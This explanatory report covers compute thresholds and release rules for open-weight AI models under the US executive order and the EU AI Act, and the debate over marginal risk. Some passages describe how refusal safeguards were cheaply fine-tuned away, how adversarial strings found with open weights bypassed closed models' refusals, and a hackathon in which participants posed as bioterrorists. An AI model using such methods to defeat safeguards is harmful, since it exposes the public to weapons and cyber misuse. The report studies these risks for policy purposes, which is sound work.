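# Compute thresholds and release rules for open-weight AI models

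## Open weights and the first compute thresholds, 2023 to 2024

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral AI's Mixtral, is an AI model whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stays on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and outsiders can only send it requests.

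Since 2023, governments have argued over whether to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models. The first major rules were US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Both identified the models of concern largely by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers whose models exceeded a set amount, known as a compute threshold, took on extra duties to report, test or document, but neither set of rules prohibited publishing weights.

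### What publishing weights allows

A language model turns a prompt into an answer by passing it through billions of numerical parameters. In training, the developer's software adjusts those parameters over many examples, and their final values are the weights. Someone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run the model without the training data.

The developer of a closed model can see incoming requests, refuse some of them, ban users, or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, explained in its 2024 report on open weights. People who download a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, for instance in a language the original developer neglected. They can also quantize it (store the weights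 at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines) or merge it with other models. All of this takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Training away the model's refusals and sharing the altered copy is just as easy. Closed models are also vulnerable, since users find prompts that get around the safeguards and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but developers of closed models keep more layers of defence.

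Users can also run an open-weight model on their own hardware. A hospital or a bank may want this because its data then stays on its own machines. This also means that outsiders can't see what users do with the model.

Developers cannot recall open weights once they have released them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can go on sharing it. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. NTIA noted, however, that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take them down has more effect. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, which is too large for a laptop, while a model with 8 billion takes up 16 gigabytes.

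A developer can give a model's weights only to vetted researchers, or release the model in stages, and still decide against full publication. Full publication can't be reversed, so a rule meant to prevent it has to take effect before the upload. Most evidence about what other people can do with a model arrives after that point. Training compute appealed to regulators partly because a developer knows it before release.

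### Counting training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For a "mixture of experts" such as Mixtral, which sends each token through only part of the network, N counts just the parameters that a token passes through.

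Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta disclosed both numbers. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers gave 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The paper gives the same total, which is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

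A tenfold difference between two compute thresholds determined whether the largest open-weight model of 2024 brought its developer any duties. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but defends it as a single number that developers can work out fairly easily.

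### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduced the legal category "dual-use foundation model". A model qualified if it was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and could be used across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples: substantially helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically across many targets; and escaping human control through deception.

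This definition describes capability and includes no compute figure. Two parts of it fit open-weight models closely. It takes ease of modification into account, and a model meets it even if the developer ships the model with safeguards. The second part makes sense for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away.

The numbers came in Section 4.2, where Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from developers. Companies had to disclose:

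- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them;
- the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour), including tests on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models these duties covered. Until then, an interim rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

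The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, and it could cover models with far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters specified in the definition. By the formula above, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens of sequence data takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

Section 4.2 required reporting companies to describe how they were protecting their model weights, even if they planned to publish them, but it contained no power to stop a release. A company could publish its weights the day after filing its reports.

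Section 4.6 of Biden's order dealt with open weights. It set no compute threshold of its own and restricted no release. Biden wrote that widely available weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, "such as the removal of ...". He gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations. The consultation was to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for research (including safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms. Elsewhere in the order, Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on overseeing the "publication" of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction.

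NTIA ran the consultation, publishing its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and accepting responses until 27 March. In the resulting report that July, NTIA judged the evidence insufficient to justify restrictions.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, ending the American thresholds after less than fifteen months. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

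### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

European legislators set their threshold ten times lower and attached more duties to it. The AI Act has two tiers of duties for "general-purpose AI models", and the upper tier covers models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

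Formally, this is a capability test that uses compute as a shortcut. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's guidelines treat this as a standard that changes over time. The compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. The European Commission's *General AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that reaching that amount cost tens of millions of euros, and counted only a handful of companies developing systemic-risk models.

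The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute before a large training run, the guidelines tell them to make the estimate before the run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the notification is due then. Otherwise, they must keep counting compute, including any used for further training after release. The notification must give the compute figure to two significant digits and the method behind it. The provider doesn't need approval to publish the model.

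A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. Under the European Commission's guidelines, safeguards, whether planned or in place, don't take a model out of the category. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the arguments, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the 10^25 threshold, so an older or modest model just above it has a better chance than one many times above it.

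The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies the criteria in an annex to the Act, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Designation matters for open-weight models because a small model can be more capable than its compute suggests.

### The open-source exemption and where it ends

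The Act exempts free and open-source models below the systemic-risk tier from some requirements. Their providers do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about either.

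To qualify for the exemption, according to the guidelines, a provider must publish the model's weights, information on its architecture and instructions for using it, and must not charge for access. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may include proportionate limits on uses that would endanger public safety or fundamental rights, but the European Commission lists several common terms that disqualify a model, including research-only clauses and extra licensing above a certain number of users. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, so on the Commission's reading, even the smaller Llama 3.1 models would miss the exemption.

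The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, whatever their licence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, providers of these models have further duties beyond the ordinary ones. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

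Several of these duties assume control that the developer of an open-weight model no longer has after release. The developer can test the model beforehand as thoroughly as any other, but afterwards it learns of an incident only if somebody reports one, and protecting the weights from theft has little point once anyone can download them. The obligation to mitigate systemic risk lasts for the model's whole life, so the developer realistically has to meet it before publication. If it can't find adequate mitigations, it may have to withhold the weights, which is the closest the Act comes to restricting release.

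Most people who modify a published model avoid the Act's duties for model providers. The European Commission considers them providers only if the change is significant, and the working test is whether they used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or further training on some 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly two millionths of that threshold. Someone who removes the model's refusals by light fine-tuning would therefore have none of these duties, and the original developer would be responsible for anticipating such a change.

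### Enforcement since 2025, and the problem of recall

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its guidelines explain how it will interpret the rules when enforcing them, but they don't bind providers or the courts. The AI Omnibus legislative package postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk AI systems, now due in December 2027. The general-purpose rules went ahead on schedule (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). On 24 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission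 was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Uploading weights to a public repository counts as putting a model on the market, and the developer who uploads them is the provider, wherever it is based. By Meta's published figures, Llama 3.1 405B is over the threshold, so it is presumed to be a systemic-risk model. Because the model came out before August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection. The list will matter most for models whose developers, unlike Meta, do not publish parameter and token counts.

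For a model already on the market, the Commission can demand documents and access for testing. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it can also ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or "withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. Before making such a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there binding.

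A developer can recall a closed model by switching it off, but it is far from clear what recalling published weights would mean. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as a measure to get a system back, take it out of service or disable its use. The developer of an open-weight model could delete its own copies, ask hosting sites to do the same, end its hosted service and warn users, but it could not disable copies on other people's machines. Article 93 requests also go only to providers, a term that doesn't cover the repository hosting the file or the people who have downloaded it. A recall might still reduce use of a very large model, which needs data-centre hardware and often a commercial host. For a model that fits on a single desktop computer, it would do little more than stop the developer from distributing new copies.

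## The marginal-risk critique and the US decision not to restrict

Nobody can recall published weights, so the researchers who wanted to restrict them in 2023 had to argue mostly from harms that had not happened yet. Critics replied that these researchers had not shown how much open weights added to existing dangers. In July 2024 NTIA largely agreed with the critics, but it wanted the US government to keep the option of restricting later models.

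### The case for restriction in 2023

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) were concerned about models "likely to be developed in the near future" that could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that for some of these models, the risks of publication would outweigh the benefits, and that developers should withhold the weights, at least at first. They did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish.

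Much of their argument is about why models differ from open-source software. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people look for bugs and a fix is usually quick to write and share. Seger and colleagues expected releasing highly capable models to help attackers more. A model's flaws take a long time to study and often have no simple fix, and the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version. Attackers can fine-tune the model or remove its filters. Users could remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, by deleting one line of code. Open weights can also help attackers get around the safeguards of closed models. Researchers had used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that get past a model's refusals, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

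Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risks before publishing a model and to let testers fine-tune it as an attacker would. If developers would not do this voluntarily, governments could compel them through liability, fines or licences. The researchers did not choose among these tools or propose a compute threshold.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment for *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to pose openly as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, so a release would probably not start a pandemic.

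Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2 70B, then one of the largest open-weight models: Meta's own chat version and a copy, which the researchers called "Spicy", that outside developers had fine-tuned to answer anything. The prompts were deliberately blatant. Even the weak safeguards of 2023 could catch a self-declared terrorist, so Meta's version could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards.

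Meta's version almost always refused to help, while Spicy almost always tried to. Within one to three hours, several participants learned that someone with laboratory skills could feasibly obtain the virus. None of them produced a complete plan, though one came very close. The researchers, who could recognise the model's mistakes, got Spicy to guide them through the easiest route in half an hour. Creating Spicy cost about $200, while they estimated that renting the computers to train Llama 2 70B would cost $3 million to $6 million.

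The hackathon is good evidence that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from published weights, but much weaker evidence that the model made a biological attack easier, because it had no comparison group using only a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that even if the information is available elsewhere, a tutor who gathers and explains it saves non-experts a lot of work, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. They may well be right, but they did not measure either effect.

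They proposed using liability, rather than an outright ban, to avoid the spread of weights. A developer that published weights, or failed to protect them from theft, would pay for any catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it. Nuclear plant operators have a similar liability. Developers would also need insurance, which would cost more for models with greater biological abilities. Developers that released weights without it would face severe criminal penalties. If no insurer would cover a model, the developer could not legally publish its weights.

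### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), the best-known reply, was published in February 2024, the month NTIA opened its consultation. It argued that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much open weights add to the risk that society already faces from closed models and from older technology such as web search. Some of its 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

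They traced both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models to five properties: broader access, greater customisability, use on local hardware, and the developer's inability to withdraw the model or monitor its use. They cautioned that some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and they described the economic benefits as largely undocumented.

For the risks, they borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and set out six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse:

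1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the existing risk without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with AI.
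6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The exception was Thiel and colleagues' study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Thiel's team estimated that under 1 percent of the material on abuse forums was photorealistic and computer-generated, traced most of those images to Stable Diffusion, and explained why watermarking and monitoring fail once the weights are public.

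Gopal and colleagues got full credit only for identifying the threat. They had not described how a bioterrorist would manage without the model, or compared the model with web search or with a closed model whose safeguards the user had bypassed. Kapoor and colleagues also pointed to two studies from early 2024, by the think tank RAND and by OpenAI, in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding what they would need for a biological attack. Seger and colleagues did no better on cyberattacks, because they had described the threat only broadly, as malware, and had not named likely attackers or shown that open models had contributed to any incident.

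That last criticism is a little unfair to researchers who were writing about future models and could not have pointed to past incidents. Kapoor and colleagues did say that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it does not show on its own that open weights increase the risk. By the same reasoning, a low score is not evidence that open weights are safe.

They also worked through two cases themselves. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers have long had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. The researchers also knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open-weight models to find flaws. Closed models were not obviously safer. Requests to find bugs are usually legitimate, so a provider can't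 easily identify criminals, and when the researchers tested ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B on the same faulty code, both found the flaw. Defenders can also use these models to find and fix bugs in their own software before attackers find them.

Kapoor and colleagues listed the assumptions behind this judgement, which were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not shift the balance dramatically toward attackers.

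The second case was non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made without their consent. They judged the marginal risk considerable. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with cruder machine-learning methods. But someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share it with people who have no technical skill. Developers of closed models can enforce guardrails against this, and images made with open models had already harmed real people.

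Even so, Kapoor and colleagues did not recommend restricting the image models. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and they had already spread too widely for restriction to be practical. The researchers thought it more practical to target the versions tailored for making such images and the sites that distribute the images.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" acknowledges that its six steps can't determine whether a developer should release a model. The steps include no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. They also cover only known kinds of misuse, so they leave out risks nobody has thought of yet.

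Another weakness is that the estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. If closed-model developers improve their safeguards, the marginal risk of an open model goes up, even though the open model hasn't changed. An analyst who compares each new open-weight model with the previous one may find only a small added risk every time, even if the total increase across the series is large.

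### Image models and compute thresholds

In the main text of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues ask policymakers to justify rules that impose heavy compliance costs, and warn that open developers could hardly meet strict duties on liability or watermarking. They do not argue against any particular compute threshold. Much the same group had made the argument about compute two months earlier in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). They noted that the best-documented harms from open models were child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. They called proposals to license "compute-intensive models" "mismatched" to these harms because the image models responsible take far less compute to train.

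Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues published a three-page version, *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, in *Science* in October 2024. It kept the point about compute licensing, according to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki about academic papers.

The argument is effective against compute thresholds proposed as a remedy for abusive images, but the American and European thresholds had other purposes. Biden's order was about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and the models most likely to contribute to those are large general-purpose ones. A threshold can miss every image generator and still cover the models that could help someone make a pathogen. Whether it does depends on how closely training compute corresponds to that ability, and the brief contains no evidence on this. Neither threshold came with a licence requirement, the kind of rule that Bommasani and colleagues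 were criticising.

For biological weapons and cyberattacks, Bommasani and colleagues argued instead that the evidence of marginal risk was weak and that governments might do more good further downstream, for example by having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers. If they are right, this counts against capability thresholds for releasing weights as much as against compute thresholds.

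### NTIA's recommendation in July 2024

NTIA's *Recommendations*, its policy advice to Biden, adopted the marginal-risk standard and found the evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be.

One of NTIA's reasons against a ban was that it would cut off evidence, because researchers and regulators learn about open models by studying the ones in circulation. This argument is awkward because no one can recall an open model after its release, so the evidence might arrive too late to act on. NTIA's answer was to watch closed models, which usually gain new abilities first and so give some warning of what open models will do later.

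In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA proposed a three-step plan. The government would first collect evidence by funding research, encouraging or requiring audits of leading closed models, and keeping a list of specific risks. Each risk would have its own warning indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. Finally, they would consider acting where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Kapoor and colleagues had left out this weighing of risks against benefits, although NTIA conceded that both are extremely difficult to quantify. The critics were open to this kind of monitoring, and had called early-warning indicators an important investment in *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*,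 a blog post about their brief.

The government's possible responses included allowing only hosted access to a model, ordering platforms not to carry its weights, and banning public distribution altogether. NTIA suggested that export-control law might already give the government this power, and otherwise Congress could act. NTIA also expected First Amendment objections, which the Center for Democracy and Technology had discussed in its comments (CDT 2024). Restrictions would also depend on other countries adopting similar ones.

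The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model reaching a new capability and an open-weight model matching it. Restricting weights works best during this period, because afterwards the capability may be impossible to remove from circulation. Organisations responding to the consultation disagreed about how long the runway is. Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year, and the Center for AI Policy at around a year and a half. Stability AI counted about eight months between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, while Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

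By 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the closed ones, which leaves little time to monitor first and act later. Biden had allowed nine months for the NTIA report alone, and a restriction would then have needed a new rule or a statute. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Some of the evidence was supposed to come from reports that Biden's order required of developers, but that requirement ended when Trump revoked the order six months after NTIA's report.

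### Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B

NTIA accepted training compute only as a first step for identifying models that deserve a closer look, alongside other factors such as training data, architecture, number of users and tested abilities. It also warned that better algorithms and hardware could make any numerical measure obsolete. Its example was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Of the two, only Llama 2 70B had enough parameters for Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

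This is a strong objection to counting parameters, but a much weaker one to counting compute. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. Six times parameters times tokens gives:

Llama 2 70B: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

The smaller, newer model had just over a ninth as many parameters, but Meta trained it on more than seven times as much text, so training the two took about the same amount of compute. Almost any compute threshold would have treated them alike. The newer model did get better results from slightly less compute, which gives some support to NTIA's warning. But one pair of models is weak evidence of how fast compute thresholds go out of date, and NTIA took the benchmark results from a post on a developers' blog.

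By the same calculation, the model that Gopal and colleagues used in their hackathon took less than a tenth of the compute at the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of that at the American one. Their experiment therefore tested none of the models that the thresholds were meant to catch. This is consistent with their argument, since they thought that current models had arguably not yet become too dangerous to publish.

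NTIA also noted that cheaper training is a reason both to lower a compute threshold and to keep the rule narrow. A fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models as the compute needed for a given ability falls, but a broad rule gets harder to enforce as more people become able to train such models.

### Later evidence on biology and cyberattacks

Biology researchers have since run the comparison that the hackathon lacked, in trials during 2025 and 2026 that gave some novices a language model and others only the internet. Broadly, the newer models helped novices a good deal with answering questions and writing plans, and less clearly with laboratory work. The early 2024 finding that models gave no significant advantage over the internet alone therefore looks out of date for planning, while the brief's point that laboratory skill is a separate obstacle has held up better. Most of these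 trials used closed models, so they indicate what an open-weight model of similar ability could do with its safeguards removed. They do not show that anyone has used one this way.

There is now evidence from real cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally written for authorised security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who illicitly sell access to closed models). This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

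This doesn't directly overturn the 2024 judgement, because Kapoor and colleagues had assessed the discovery of unknown flaws and most of these attackers used known ones. But it does provide an official report of criminals attacking real organisations with the help of open models, which was missing in 2024. It is hard to estimate how much of the increase comes from open weights, since some attackers bought access to closed models instead. The developer of a closed model can at least look for those accounts and shut them down.

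The assumptions behind the low rating have held up less well. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Better access to tools does little for defenders who can't readily use them. But software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June. In December NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title alone casts doubt on the assumption that better models would leave the balance roughly where it was. NCSC was writing about frontier models, but by NTIA's reasoning open-weight models will have the same abilities once the runway ends.

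## How well compute and capability tests sort models, 2024 to 2026

NTIA accepted training compute only as a way to find models that deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the fullest case for this use. It argued that compute was the best first filter regulators had, but that it should not settle what a developer must finally do about a model. That limit on its use has held up well, but the claim that compute is the best first filter has become harder to defend because developers now get far more capability from the same amount of training compute.

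### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, but can test the model only after building it. Compute also tracks cost. At a rather optimistic 2024 price for renting chips, they put the final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so thresholds at those levels leave out university groups and most startups. Companies that rent out computers can check a customer's usage without seeing the model or its data. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the rule gets a weaker model if it uses the same algorithm.

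Anyone can count the parameters in an open-weight model's published file. But the file doesn't record how many tokens the developer trained on, so outsiders still have to rely on the developer for that half of the compute calculation.

Compute is more loosely linked to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They conclude that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and less final the duties it triggers should be, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model. They also accept precautions based on compute alone, if the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. By that reasoning, a compute threshold could justify holding weights back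 until the developer has tested the model, but not permanently banning their release.

They were less sure about specialised biological models, for which Biden's order set its lower threshold. Tools that predict protein structures, for example, need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to include them covers many more developers. Data quality also matters more for such tools.

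### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a number fixed in law. Hooker called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a line that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes.

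Heim and Koessler accept the uncertainty and argue that it is why a filter is needed: regulators examine the largest models because these might be dangerous. Heim and Koessler also complained that Hooker had described the existing rules inaccurately. Biden's order used its threshold to require reports, and the EU lets a provider show that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk.

Hooker also thought that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler agree that abilities can appear suddenly, but they see this as a reason to watch models trained with more compute than any before, since nobody has yet seen what such models can do.

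The remaining objection is that developers can improve a model without adding much training compute. Heim and Koessler replied that such gains come gradually, so regulators can lower the threshold over time, or set it about ten times lower from the start as a buffer. They estimated that refinements after pretraining, the main training run, could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. But they did not expect such refinements to let a model skip several generations, and they advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in mid-2024, but later evidence has weakened it more than any other part of their defence.

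### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, now accounts for much of what the best models can do. The clearest figures come from a debate between OpenAI and Anthropic over how to slow AI development. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed limits based partly on it. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), argues that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning and has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news outlet's account of the exchange, gives these numbers for four OpenAI models. The capability index combines many benchmarks, and a lower loss is better.

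| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses after pretraining, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. It also beats GPT-4.5, which clearly had better pretraining. Loss isn't compute, but the similar losses suggest that the first three models had similar pretraining runs, so a rule that counted only those runs would probably have treated them alike. The EU's rule does better here because the Act's recitals also count compute used after pretraining. Kaplan warned that if governments or companies capped pretraining, laboratories would switch to smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. Counting only pretraining compute would create the same incentive.

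The compute behind distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is harder to count. A developer that trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens uses about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, whether the text comes from web pages or from a much stronger model's answers. The model trained on those answers may be far more capable. The EU's recitals mention the generation of synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it.

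Users can also get better results from a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A hundred attempts at a problem, each with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, would take 2 × 10^18 operations. That is a five-millionth of the EU threshold, and none of it counts as training. The developer of a closed model can limit how long it works on a request, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it for as long as they can pay for the hardware.

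### Sixfold a year

Better training algorithms erode a threshold even if developers do none of this. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the compute needed for a given ability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / 6^t

It falls tenfold in log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 6^3 = 216:

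10^26 / 216 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

Biden signed his order about three years ago, in October 2023. On this estimate, a developer in late 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations at that time while using less compute than Meta used for Llama 2 70B. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of their $70 million training run to about $120,000.

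These numbers are very sensitive to the rate. An earlier study with the same lead author, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At 2.8, a tenfold fall takes about 27 months, and the equivalent of 10^26 after three years is about 4 × 10^24 rather than 5 × 10^23. Estimates from benchmarks can also be too high if developers have tuned their newer models to do well on those benchmarks.

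Another reason to doubt the three-year figure is that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example in which an architecture saves only about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A rate measured on large models may therefore overstate how well a developer can do with little compute.

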